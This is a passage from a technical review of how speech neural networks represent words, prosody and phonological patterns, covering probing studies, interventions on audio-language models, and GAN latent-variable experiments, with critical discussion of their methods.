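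The result doesn't show that the networks represent what words mean. Each word could have its own distinctive pattern without the pattern for "cat" being any closer to the one for "dog" than to the one for "cap". The pattern might also record a longer run of sounds. In the l of "elephant", for example, a layer could carry traces of all seven phonemes, which would identify the word without treating it as a unit. Huo and Dunbar accept this possibility. They did not subtract longer sequences because doing so would have made the regression unreliable.

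The 90% figure may also be too high. The probe has more than six million weights (768 values per frame times 8,217 words), but the recordings last only about five hours, or roughly a million frames. Many of the words probably occur just once. A probe can identify such a word only if it was trained on other frames from the same utterance, and Huo and Dunbar do not say whether they split the training and test sets by utterance. The comparison between layers is more reliable than the figure, because probes of similar size did poorly on the convolutional layer.

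Another test used no word labels. An algorithm divided the recordings where HuBERT's ninth-layer activity changed abruptly, then grouped similar segments into candidate words. Huo and Dunbar measured how much the phonemes of segments in the same group differed, with 0 meaning identical. Subtracting phonemes improved this score from 0.508 to 0.463. Subtracting three-phoneme sequences worsened it to 0.556, which suggests that the local sequence of sounds also helps the algorithm find words.

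Shen and colleagues control for related properties by reversing the probe, using regression to predict a layer's activity from several properties at once, including acoustic measurements, phonemes and the speaker's identity. They then leave out one property and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. Researchers also regress out properties of speech in this way before using a network to predict brain activity.

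The reversed probe can give very different results. In wav2vec 2.0, an ordinary probe identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and phonemes with 70.3%, yet phonemes accounted for more of the network's activity than speakers did. The contrast was sharper in a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, where an ordinary probe could still identify phonemes from the top layers, but phonemes explained almost none of the activity there. Such comparisons depend partly on how much detail researchers use to describe each property. A small part of a layer's activity can also have a large effect on the output, so researchers have to change the activity to find out what a network uses.

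### Prosody that networks register but neglect

Prosody is the pitch, rhythm, stress and loudness of speech. It can turn "He is on the lilo" from a statement into a question, or make the same sentence sound happy or angry. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied how four audio-language models handle prosody. These models take a recording and a written question, and answer in text. One part processes the sound, and a connecting part converts the result for a large language model, which produces the answer. A wrong answer might mean that the prosody was lost before it reached the language model, or that the language model misinterpreted it, or registered it correctly but gave it too little weight.

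The test materials used the same words with different prosody, so that a probe could not succeed by reading the words:

- IViE has 430 recordings of three sentence pairs, in which 72 British speakers read each sentence as a statement or a question. In one pair the pronoun also changes.
- CREMA-D has 4,348 recordings of actors speaking in a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice.
- VESUS has 10,073 recordings with the same four emotions, and none of the four networks had trained on it.

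Peng and Nuchged first used linear probes to test what information reached the language model. In three of the networks, the probes identified the emotion with 69–92% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Probes of networks with the same design but random weights mostly scored between 38% and 60%, another sign of how much information an untrained network passes on. The fourth network, Phi-4-multimodal, preserved the difference between questions and statements, but by the time the emotional recordings reached the language model, probes identified the emotion no better than they did with random weights.

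To examine the language model itself, Peng and Nuchged used a logit lens, which applies the network's own output weights to an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last, to find out which answer the output would favour. The lens has no weights of its own to train, so it cannot learn the task. They scored it by the probability that the output would favour the answer "question" more strongly for a randomly chosen question than for a randomly chosen statement. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They excluded one combination of network and test material because of overlap with training data. In eight of the remaining eleven, the best layer scored between 0.81 and 1.00.

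They then compared this with the networks' answers under three conditions. The network received only a transcript, the recording, or a transcript with the prosody spelled out, as in "asking a question". The measure of use is the share of the possible improvement that the recording achieved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{recording} - \text{transcript only}}{\text{transcript with description} - \text{transcript only}}$$

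On a further set of emotional recordings, for instance, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.207 with the transcript, 0.680 with the recording and 0.991 with the description. The recording therefore achieved 0.473 of a possible 0.784, or 60%. The results for the main materials were mostly lower:

| Network | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24%, weak signal inside |
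| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23%, weak signal inside | 16%, weak signal inside |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | excluded | 59% |

Peng and Nuchged classify seven of the eleven results as underuse, where the language model encoded the prosody well but its answers reflected it only partly. In the most striking case, DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every recording in IViE, although a linear probe on one of its late layers separated the questions from the statements perfectly. The evidence on questions is weaker for the other three networks. The lens scored about 0.8, but a stricter measure of how much a linear probe could learn from the same layer gave low values, and the value for Audio Flamingo 3 was not significantly different from zero.

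A signal that a probe can read might still have no effect on the answer. To test this, Peng and Nuchged changed the language model's activity at the layer where the lens worked best and let the rest of the computation run as usual. In one intervention, they added a multiple of the difference between the average activity for two classes, such as angry and neutral:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$$

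For this experiment they split the emotions into pairs, which gave eighteen combinations of network and pair. In all eighteen, a larger $\alpha$ made the corresponding answer more likely. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, initially recognised 36.6% of the angry recordings in CREMA-D. This rose to 75.9% at $\alpha = 1$ and 100% at $\alpha = 2$.

The rise to 100% does not mean that the network became better at detecting anger, because the intervention adds the same amount to every recording, whatever the speaker's tone. A network that always answered "angry" would also label every angry recording correctly. Peng and Nuchged found that a strong enough intervention also changed some answers for neutral recordings, and they describe the effect as a bias towards one answer. The experiment does show that this direction in the layer's activity can control the answer.

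Swapping activity between recordings is a more natural intervention. Peng and Nuchged took the activity one recording produced at the chosen layer and inserted it while the network processed a recording with the opposite prosody. The answers shifted towards the inserted prosody in every combination they tested. A similar swap in the first layer had almost no effect in the two networks where they tried it, so merely disturbing the computation does not explain the result.

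The swaps also suggest why DeSTA2.5-Audio called everything a statement. Inserting activity from a question into a statement multiplied the odds of the answer "question" by more than 1,000 on average, and the reverse swap reduced them by a similar factor. Since the inserted activity came from ordinary recordings, the odds probably also differ greatly between questions and statements without any intervention. A strong bias towards "statement" would hide this difference in the final answers. In that case, the network does use prosody, but prosody never raises the odds enough to make "question" the more likely answer.

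Peng and Nuchged also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activity as a few active features from a large set. In 17 of the 18 combinations, changing between 33 and 102 features, at most 0.5% of the set, produced the desired answer for almost every relevant recording. In two of the networks, some of these features varied with loudness, a known cue to emotion. The features for questions were only weakly related to the slope of the pitch.

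A listener and one of these networks could have much the same information about a speaker's tone and still respond to it differently. The study tested only written answers, so it is still unknown whether networks underuse prosody in the same way when they generate speech. In a speech generator, researchers can change a latent variable and measure the effect on the sound.

### When linguistic structure appears during training

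Probing a finished network does not directly show how its structure arose. Some of that structure may come from the network's design or from acoustic properties that speech shares with other sounds. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training six networks on 831 hours of Dutch and analysing copies saved every 1,000 training steps up to step 100,000. Two were wav2vec 2.0 networks, two were HuBERT networks from the first round of training, and two were HuBERT networks from the second round, which takes its training targets from the first round's internal activity. For comparison, they used a wav2vec 2.0 network trained on 900 hours of non-speech sounds.

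They measured nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to the grammatical links between words in a sentence. For categories such as phonemes, they avoided classifier accuracy, which can miss gradual changes between saved copies, and measured how well the categories formed separate clusters. If $a$ is an example's average distance from others in its own category, and $b$ its average distance from those in the nearest other category, its score is

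$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An example with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ scores 0.6. A score near 0 means the categories overlap. All the test recordings came from one speaker, so differences between voices could not affect the clusters.

In a wav2vec 2.0 network trained on Dutch, the match with acoustics rose sharply in the first 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. At around 10,000 steps, most of the linguistic measures began to exceed those of a network of the same design trained on non-speech sounds. The measure for parts of speech did so at about 25,000 steps, and the measure for sentence structure at about 50,000. This comparison is stronger evidence of learning than a high final score, because the networks shared a design and only one was trained on speech.

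The time course also helps separate correlated properties. If a probe detected sentence structure only through the identity of words, its score should have risen as soon as words became distinct. In these networks, the score for sentence structure rose later. The delay is not conclusive, because the probe might need very clear information about words before it could detect how they relate.

Sentence structure emerged last in all six networks, but the rest of the order depended on the training task. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustics emerged first, then phonemes, syllables and words together, and finally grammar. In second-round HuBERT, whose targets already reflect some linguistic structure, these developed more nearly in parallel. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*,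 that distinctions between phonemes emerged before distinctions between words, followed by grammar. A broadly similar order in children would be weak evidence of a shared process, because sentence structure depends on longer stretches of speech than phonemes do for any learner.

In the Dutch study, De Heer Kloots and colleagues also examined meaning, which the word probes left open. They tested whether networks distinguish words that sound the same, and whether words with similar meanings produce similar activity. Networks trained on Dutch did better on both measures than the one trained on other sounds. But many of the identical-sounding pairs were forms of the same word, such as the present and past tense of a verb, so the sentence's grammar could help distinguish them. Speakers may also pronounce such pairs slightly differently, and the measure of meaning may pick up similarities in form.

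*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) examined when networks learn prosody as well as phonemes. Infants respond to pitch very early, while their phoneme categories adapt to their native language more gradually over the first year, so one might expect networks to learn prosody first too. Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on English and scored their probes with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false answers.

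After only 100 training steps, the score for detecting boundaries between phonemes was 0.65–0.68, and it eventually reached 0.76–0.79. The score for identifying phonemes rose from about 0.18 to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0. Probes could also read absolute pitch early, from the lowest layers. How early a property became readable thus depended less on whether it belonged to prosody or phonemes than on how directly a probe could read it from the sound. Boundaries often coincide with abrupt acoustic changes, whereas the same phoneme can sound different in different words.

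A time course shows only when each kind of structure appears, and one kind may precede another without contributing to it. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest testing for a contribution directly by suppressing information about word forms throughout training and checking whether sentence structure still develops.

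## Controlling generated speech by changing internal variables

The effects of internal variables are easier to test in a generator than in a network that takes in speech. In a generator with 100 latent variables, a researcher can change one, keep the other 99 fixed, and compare the two sounds. Any difference must come from the changed variable, because the generator has no other input and the same values always produce the same sound. Researchers can also edit the first layer's weights or steer the internal features of text-to-speech models.

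Correlating hidden activity with a sound gives weaker evidence of cause than changing the activity does. Suppose a channel in a middle layer is active whenever the output contains an s. The channel may produce the s, or another channel may produce it while both depend on the same earlier layer. Latent variables differ because the experimenter draws them at random, so nothing in the network can influence them. If one variable tends to be high when the output contains an s, either it helps produce the s or the correlation is a coincidence. With 100 variables, a few coincidences are likely, so researchers still have to change the variables and generate new sounds to check.

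Changing a network's internal variables shows what controls its output, but not whether speakers control their speech in a similar way. Turning up the loudness of a formant synthesiser's hiss produces an s, for example, but nobody regards that as evidence about speakers.

### Whether the network shortens aspiration after s

For *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, Beguš trained a WaveGAN on 5,463 short stretches of speech. Of these, 4,930 began with p, t or k followed by a vowel, as in "pit", and 533 had an s before the consonant, as in "spit". He stopped after 12,255 training steps, about 716 passes through the recordings, when the generated sounds first became clear enough to measure. Further training might have improved them, but he wanted to compare the network with children who are still learning.

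He then generated 2,000 sounds. He measured the aspiration in all 156 that contained an s, a consonant and a vowel, and in the first 158 that had no s. The table gives average durations estimated by regression.

| | Without s | After s | Reduction after s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | 57.0 ms | 24.6 ms | 57% |
| Generated sounds | 61.5 ms | 38.7 ms | 37% |

The network learned to shorten aspiration after s, but not by enough. In 19 of the 156 sounds with an s (12.2%), the aspiration lasted longer than in any training recording with an s, where the maximum was 65 ms. The longest lasted 109 ms. (The main text of the paper gives the effect of s as −2.79, but the supplement shows that this is the regression's intercept, which corresponds to the 61.5 ms without an s. The effect is −0.46 on a logarithmic scale, which makes aspiration after s about 0.63 times as long.)

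Part of the shortfall may come from the measurements. The durations for the training recordings are based on TIMIT's labels, while Beguš measured the generated sounds himself. In one recording, aspiration lasted 1.17 times as long as the s by TIMIT's labels but only 0.77 times as long by Beguš's measurement. He also could not always tell whether a generated consonant was p, t or k, so the comparison does not adjust for the longer aspiration of k.

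Beguš compares the network's errors with those of children. In a 1980 study by Bond and Wilson, children who could already pronounce both consonants generally had shorter aspiration after s, but the longest aspiration in the study came after an s. The network's errors do resemble the children's, but many kinds of learner would make similar ones. Nine in ten of the network's training recordings had no s, so a learner that had only partly separated the two patterns would tend to make the aspiration after s too long.

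A few outputs differed from the training data in other ways. In about two of every 3,000 outputs, the s was followed directly by a vowel, which never happened in the recordings. Occasionally an output began with two consonants such as p and t. Beguš takes these as signs that the network can recombine individual sounds, but they are too rare to establish this. A generator that sometimes failed to produce the silence before a p would also produce an s followed by a vowel.

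### Finding the variables that control s

To find out how the network produces an s, Beguš generated another 3,800 sounds and labelled each for whether it contained one. Only 271 did, or 7.1%. He then used logistic regression to estimate how each latent variable affects the odds of an s:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{s})}{1-P(\text{s})} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{100} \beta_i z_i$$

A coefficient of 1.36, for example, means that raising the variable from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of an s by $e^{1.36}$, or about 3.9. Beguš fitted several versions of the regression, some allowing for curved relationships, and the same seven variables ranked highest. In one linear version, their coefficients were all between 1.27 and 1.37 in size, some positive and some negative. The estimates for the other variables were clearly smaller, although he calls the cut-off somewhat arbitrary.

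He tested the seven variables by setting each to 1 or −1, whichever favoured an s, and drawing the other 93 at random. Of 100 new sounds, 73 contained an s or a similar sound. The linear version gives a probability of about 96% for these settings if all the other variables are zero, so it predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. This is unsurprising, because the regression estimates so many coefficients from only 271 examples of s.

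Beguš also set variables far beyond the range of −1 to 1 used in training. With the variable $z_{11}$ at −15, 87 of 100 sounds contained an s, and at −25 the number rose to 96. To check that the regression had picked out the right variables, he set 31 of them, one at a time, to 4.5 or −4.5 and generated 100 sounds for each. Variables with larger coefficients generally produced more sounds with an s, while several with small coefficients left the proportion close to the usual 7%.

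The seven variables also affect how loud the s is. Beguš changed each one from −4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5 while holding the rest constant. The s gradually weakened and then disappeared, at a point that differed from one generated sound to another, and the aspiration of an ordinary p, t or k often appeared in its place. To rule out a change in overall volume, he compared the s with the following vowel, and found that it weakened relative to the vowel for six of the seven variables. The exception, $z_{74}$, seems mainly to change the balance of frequencies in the s.

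At extreme values, the variables differed in their effects on the frequencies of the hiss, but just before the s disappeared, these differences were no longer significant. Several variables therefore jointly affect whether an s occurs, and each may also affect how it sounds.

### Copying part of a word

Many languages repeat part of a word to change its meaning, a process called reduplication. For example, "pula" might become "pupula". A learner who had heard "papala" and "tatala" might have memorised "pa" and "ta" as optional beginnings, and would then turn a new word, "kala", into "pakala" or "takala". Only a learner who had understood the copying would say "kakala". In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could learn a simple repetition pattern, and argued that simple neural networks could not.

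In *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Beguš (2020) trained a ciwGAN on 996 recordings of one speaker saying invented words. Most words occurred both in a plain form and in a reduplicated form, with the first syllable repeated. The 27 words that began with s occurred only in the plain form. The network had two code variables. The training data did not indicate which plain word belonged with which reduplicated one.

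| Values of the two code variables | Reduplicated words in 100 sounds |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 22 |
| 0 and 1 | 60 |
| 5 and 0 | 2 |
| 0 and 5 | 87 |

The codes came to distinguish plain from reduplicated words, but much more sharply when set to 5 than when set to 1, the value used in training. Beguš also generated 100 series of 25 sounds, moving gradually from one code to the other in each series and keeping the other 98 variables constant. The word changed between plain and reduplicated in 45 series, and in about 25 of these the extra syllable was the only major difference. Beguš shows that this is far more than would be expected if the network paired plain and reduplicated words at random. But random pairing is easy to reject, because 98 of the 100 inputs stayed the same and small changes to a generator's input usually cause small changes in the sound.

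Words with s provide a harder test because no reduplicated word beginning with s occurred in training. Beguš used regression on 1,000 labelled sounds and found that the variable $z_{90}$ controlled the presence of s. He then set $z_{90}$ to 7 and the code for reduplication to 7.25. In 33 of 100 sounds, the network produced a reduplicated word beginning with s, such as "sasiru". The other 67 were unreduplicated words with s or reduplicated words with other consonants. None of the 100 sounds combined two clearly different consonants, as "pasiru" would.

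The absence of such mixed words counts against the idea that the network had merely memorised optional beginnings, but it does not show that the network copies the s. At such a high value, $z_{90}$ might turn any p, t or similar consonant into an s wherever it occurs. This would change both p's in a familiar word such as "papiru" and give "sasiru" without any copying of s. A researcher could check by slowly raising $z_{90}$ during a reduplicated word. If the two consonants always changed at the same point, even when their surroundings differed, they would probably share a representation.

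Beguš repeated the experiment with a plain WaveGAN, which has no codes and no Q-network. With one pair of settings, only 1 of 100 sounds was a reduplicated word with s, and with another pair, 4 were. The pressure to make codes recoverable seems to help, but the comparison used only one network of each design, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### Nasal vowels in English and French

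In these experiments, a few variables had fairly clear effects. Chen and Elsner (2023), in *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, tested whether this holds for nasality, the quality a sound has when air also flows through the nose. Vowel nasality is contrastive in French, meaning that it can distinguish two words by itself. "Pote" (buddy) and "ponte" (a clutch of eggs) differ only in whether the vowel is nasal. English vowels become nasal before nasal consonants, as in "ban", but their nasality alone never distinguishes two words.

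Chen and Elsner trained one ciwGAN on 8,729 English word endings and another on 4,686 French ones, each consisting of a vowel and a consonant. They then generated 3,840 English sounds and used another neural network to detect nasality, because labelling the sounds by ear would have taken a lot of work. Like Beguš, they used regression to identify the variables most closely related to nasality, then varied these between −5 and 5 to see how the sounds changed.

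In English, seven variables were closely related to nasal consonants, but only two strongly controlled them when changed one at a time. When Chen and Elsner changed both together, one determined the result and the other had no clear effect. Another seven variables were related to nasal vowels, but changing them did not consistently make the vowels more or less nasal. The two of these with the strongest statistical relation to nasal vowels mainly affected the consonants. Whenever the detector found a nasal vowel, it also found a nasal consonant.

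The French network had separate variables for nasal consonants and nasal vowels. One variable mainly controlled the consonants, and another had some influence. Nasal vowels tended to appear when one variable was positive and another was negative. Chen and Elsner conclude that the networks encode nasality differently depending on whether it is contrastive, and that this supports Beguš's broader claim that such networks are good at learning phonology. But they reject the idea that each phonological feature has its own variable.

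Chen and Elsner also examined the effect of frequency. In the original French data, 1,031 word endings had a nasal vowel and an ordinary consonant, but only 47 had a nasal vowel and a nasal consonant. They trained a new network on equal numbers of all four vowel and consonant combinations, using only o and its nasal counterpart as vowels. Unlike the original French network, this one had no variables that controlled nasal vowels alone. A new English network, trained on equal numbers of word endings with and without nasal consonants, did have variables that affected nasal vowels. It also produced some nasal vowels before ordinary consonants, a combination they had not included as a separate type in the English data.

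This result weakens the explanation based on contrast, because nasality still distinguished words in the balanced French data, yet separate control of the vowels disappeared. How often nasal vowels and nasal consonants occur together may matter more. They rarely occurred together in the original French data, so a network could easily treat them as unrelated. In the balanced data, half of all nasal vowels preceded a nasal consonant. Restricting the vowels to o may also have contributed.

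The finding that no variable regularly controlled nasal vowels in English depends on how they were detected. TIMIT has no labels for nasal vowels, so Chen and Elsner trained one classifier to recognise vowels and another to recognise nasal sounds, using nasal consonants as examples. They counted a sound as a nasal vowel if it passed both classifiers. An English vowel that is only slightly nasal may not sound enough like an n to pass, and one that passes may do so only because an n is close by. The French recordings had labels for nasal vowels, so some of the difference between the languages may come from the different detectors.

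### One variable for each feature, or several that interact

Chen and Elsner's results conflict more with the strongest descriptions of Beguš's experiments than with the experiments themselves. They were responding to the claim, which they attribute to several of his papers, that variables and features correspond almost one to one. His experiment on aspiration had already linked s to at least seven variables, and he described the learning as gradual, not all-or-nothing. In *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations*, Beguš (2020) reports that a single variable controlled whether a word had a prefix, but that rule-like changes to the word arose from that variable's interaction with others.

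It is also hard to tell from the French results whether the two variables for nasal vowels really interact. Suppose a vowel becomes nasal whenever the first variable minus the second is greater than 4. Each variable then contributes separately, but on a grid of values from −5 to 5, nasal vowels would still fill the corner where the first is high and the second is low. That corner would have a slanted edge, and setting the first variable to 5 and the second to 0 would be enough to make the vowel nasal. If the network instead required two conditions, such as the first variable being above 2 and the second below −2, the corner would be square and those settings would fail.

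Counting variables can also be misleading. The regression for s adds up the effects of many variables, and this weighted sum is a single quantity. Someone who described the generator's input by such sums, instead of by the original 100 numbers, might find one quantity for s where Beguš found seven variables. Chen and Elsner suggest that future work use mathematical methods that look for combinations of variables.

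In a later study, Beguš and two colleagues describe a similar tangle of effects. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained a fiwGAN on 2,209 recordings of sperm whales, which communicate in short series of clicks called codas. The network had a code of five binary variables. The researchers drew 2,500 sets of random values for the other 95 and combined every set with each value of the code they wanted to test. This makes the generator a randomised experiment in which every subject receives every dose. The average effect of changing one code variable from $t'$ to $t$ is

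$$\text{average effect} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{2500} \big[Y_i(t) - Y_i(t')\big]}{2500}$$

where $Y_i(t)$ is a property, such as the number of clicks, of the sound made from the $i$-th set of random values with the code variable at $t$. Up to a value of 1, several code variables affected the number of clicks. Beyond that, one variable continued to have a strong effect, while the effects of most of the others levelled off. Beguš and colleagues call this disentanglement and conclude that the number of clicks is mainly encoded by that one variable.

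The paper does not cite Chen and Elsner, but it suggests a possible answer to them. Interactions may be strongest at ordinary values and fade at extreme ones. Chen and Elsner tested values only up to 5, while the whale study went up to 12.5. However, the network normally operates at ordinary values, so the interactions there are part of how it works.

Barman, Mahanta and Sharma (2024), in *Deciphering Assamese Vowel Harmony with Featural InfoWaveGAN*, extended the approach to Assamese, a language of north-east India in which an i or u near the end of a word changes the vowels before it. A fiwGAN trained on 4,789 recordings of 82 words produced some new words that followed this pattern throughout and others in which only the nearest vowel changed. The statistical test used only about 22 generated items. Barman and colleagues treat Chen and Elsner's study as confirmation that latent variables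 correspond to identifiable features, but omit that study's main qualification. Their own study supports the claim that these networks can learn phonological patterns, but it does not help settle how the networks encode them, because it reports no measurements from changing individual variables.

### Whether extreme values reveal how the network normally works

Setting a variable to −25 changes the first layer's weighted sum far more than any value used in training did. Here, one unit is the most that a single variable could contribute in training. If all 100 sets of weights are about equally large and unrelated, the other 99 variables together typically contribute about $\sqrt{99/3} \approx 5.7$ units. At −25, $z_{11}$ contributes 25 units, more than four times as much. This makes it less surprising that nearly every sound contains an s, because the other variables have little influence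 left.

The later layers probably make the sound louder as well. When the input to such a layer is very large, its constants hardly matter, and doubling the input roughly doubles the output, until the generator's last function limits it. In Beguš's experiment, the hiss reached the maximum possible level in all 100 sounds when the variable was set to −25. This loudness may come more from the size of the input than from anything the network learned about s. His comparison of the s with the vowel, at values up to 4.5, is better evidence of what it learned.

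Two other variables in the same experiment, $z_{41}$ and $z_{98}$, often produced an s when set to extreme values outside the training range, although the regression on sounds generated within that range had linked them only weakly to s. Beguš suggests that the s may be a side effect of something else these variables control. He therefore concentrated on variables that were linked to s in both ranges.

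Interventions on other networks have similar problems. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often put a network into states it does not enter by itself. Even combining values from two natural states can do this. Suppose each state is a pair of numbers, and all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from zero. Some of these departures are harmless because they do not affect what later layers compute. Others activate hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that play no role in its normal operation but can still produce the expected answer.

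Beguš's test with seven variables at 1 or −1 avoids much of this problem. In training, every latent variable was drawn independently from the range between −1 and 1, so this combination was a possible input, though a very unlikely one. The rise from 7% to 73% is therefore better evidence of how the network normally works than the 96% at −25. For reduplication, the corresponding result is the difference between 22% and 60% with the codes used in training. There is no comparable evidence for the reduplicated words with s, which Beguš obtained only by setting both the code and $z_{90}$ well outside their normal ranges.

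A large departure from normal values does not by itself prove that an intervention is misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing during ordinary test sentences but could become active during an intervention. The researchers could switch them off to see whether a result depended on them. When the models chose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance from normal activity were worse than guessing at detecting this dependence. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activity than the others.

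A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each neuron in those layers within the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This reliably detected planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but was less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In three of the four unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions appeared to depend on abnormal activity in individual neurons. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one method on one grammatical task.

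Researchers could adapt this check to the generator by recording the normal range of each channel in the later layers when the output contains an s, then setting $z_{11}$ to −25 while keeping every channel within its range. If the s disappeared, the network without these limits would be producing it in a way that it does not normally use. If the s remained, the extreme value would probably be exaggerating a normal process, although an unusual combination of normal channel values could also produce the s.

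### What a control for s represents

Regression can find only variables related to properties that someone has thought to label. Beguš labelled sounds for the presence of s, so he found variables related to s. The same variables may also be related to noise at the start of a sound, to a longer consonant sequence or to a weaker vowel. Beguš and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work on whales, where researchers have to propose the properties to test. But they found that the network's code was related to the clicks' average frequency, which previous research had not considered meaningful. They later found matching patterns in recordings of real whales. This supports using the method to find patterns in data, but does not establish how the network produces them.

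A variable that turns s on and off in generated speech doesn't necessarily represent the phoneme /s/. English speakers use the same /s/ in "suit", "ask" and "bus", and it affects how they pronounce a following p. In the training data for the aspiration experiment, s occurred only at the start and always before p, t or k. The variable might therefore represent the phoneme, but it might equally represent the whole opening sequence of "spit", or just a stretch of noise before a silence.

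Measuring the aspiration while changing the s would help to separate these possibilities. Beguš reports that aspiration often appears as the s fades, but in these series he measured the loudness and frequencies of the s. If adding an s shortened the aspiration by the usual amount, this would connect the variable to the pattern the network learned. If the aspiration stayed long, the variable would control only the s. Even if the aspiration shortened, it would be unclear whether the s caused this or the variable changed both separately. To find out, researchers would have to remove the s from an intermediate layer without changing the latent variable.

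The same question arises for speakers, who may store "spit" with a plain p or shorten the aspiration by rule. To compare people with a network on the same material, Beguš's study of prefixes used invented words that he had also taught to people. Both learned changes between neighbouring sounds more easily than a pattern in which one vowel depends on another across intervening consonants. This is a closer comparison than one between a network and children who have heard different speech. But longer-distance patterns may be harder for many kinds of learner, so the shared difficulty is only modest evidence that people and the network learn in the same way.

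## Whether a network stores words whole or builds them from shared sounds

A ciwGAN with one code per word could store a separate template for each word, like the imaginary template generator, or build its words from shared sounds, like the assembler. With separate templates, it would produce the vowel at the end of "greasy" independently of the vowel in "year". Changing the code doesn't show which method the network uses, because each code produces a whole word either way.

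Šegedin and Beguš looked for an answer in the weights of the first layer. Nothing in the training requires the network to share sounds between words, and each code has enough weights to store its own template. They add that the Q-network could even discourage sharing, because the generator has to make its words easy to tell apart.

### The weights for a single word

Šegedin and Beguš fed the grid of weights for one code at a time directly into the later layers, without the constants or the random variables' contributions. Each of the nine grids produced its own word. The codes' weights were also larger on average than those of any random variable. The code's own weights therefore specify the word. This would be expected if they held a template of the word, but they could equally hold instructions for combining shared sounds.

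Next, they fed each grid's 16 columns into the later layers one at a time until they found a column that produced only a vowel. They did this for 12 vowels: two each in "greasy", "carry" and "water", and one in each of the six shorter words. This does not rule out whole-word templates, since a recording of "suit" stores the whole word and its vowel can still be cut out.

### Comparing twelve vowels

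A better test is whether the columns for similar vowels in different words resemble each other. Each column has 1,024 weights, one per channel, and Šegedin and Beguš calculated the correlation between every pair of columns $u$ and $v$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)(v_k-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)^2}}$$

Here $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the columns' averages. A value near 1 means the same channels have high weights in both columns, a value near 0 means the two columns are unrelated, and a negative value means channels with high weights in one tend to have low weights in the other.

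The columns for high vowels, which speakers produce with the tongue near the roof of the mouth, tended to correlate with each other. For example, the column for the first vowel of "greasy" correlated positively with the one for the similar vowel in a word the paper calls "beer", and negatively with those for the low vowels in "wash", "dark" and "water". The column for the last vowel of "carry" did not group with the other high vowels, but the sound it produced also had a spectrum closer to those of the low vowels. It therefore still fits the general pattern that columns producing similar sounds have similar weights.

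"Beer", "wash" and "dark" are missing from the paper's list of training words, which has "what" and "back" instead. "Beer" is presumably "year", which is on the list, but the list is probably wrong about the other two. All 630 TIMIT speakers read the same two sentences, and neither contains "what" or "back". The Linguistic Data Consortium's *TIMIT Sentences* gives one as "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". Beguš's earlier word counts also fit "dark" and "wash". The other seven words (ask, carry, greasy, like, suit, water and year) occur 4,521 times in TIMIT. Adding 644 recordings of "dark" leaves 638 of the 5,803 training recordings for "wash", which is about right for a word that every speaker read.

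The correction matters because "back" would have provided a second word with the vowel of "ask". Without it, the vowels that clearly recur in different words are those like the i of "greasy" and those like the a of "dark". The result therefore shows that the network distinguishes high from low vowels consistently across words, but not that it has a category for each English vowel. The result also comes from one trained network, and Šegedin and Beguš report no statistical test of the grouping.

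In a ciwGAN, no first-layer weight belongs to two codes, so changing the weights for "greasy" would not affect "year". The first layer therefore cannot store a vowel once and use it in both words. The words can still share a format there, just as separate dictionary entries use the same alphabet even though correcting a letter in one leaves the other unchanged. The correlations are evidence of something like a common alphabet. They count against templates in unrelated formats, the possibility Šegedin and Beguš set out to test, but not against separate templates in the same format.

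The network had some freedom not to use a common format for similar sounds, even though all nine words pass through the same later layers. Šegedin and Beguš took the column for the last vowel of "greasy", repeated it three times, and set all but 64 of its channels to zero. They did this for 16 different sets of channels, and several sets could produce a vowel without the others. The network could therefore have used one set of channels for the vowel in "greasy" and another for the vowel in "year", so the correlation between the columns is a real finding, though a modest one.

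Retraining the network on a new pronunciation of "greasy", as in the test for the assembler, could show whether the words share more than a format. If its pronunciation of "year" also changed, that change would have to come from the later layers or the constants, which all the words use.

### Splicing columns together

Šegedin and Beguš also tested whether columns behave like building blocks. They used two columns, the vowel column from "suit" and the column for the last vowel of "greasy", to make all eight possible rows of three, including two that repeat a single column. The first layer would not produce any of these rows by itself. All eight gave an s followed by a vowel, although each column on its own had given only a vowel.

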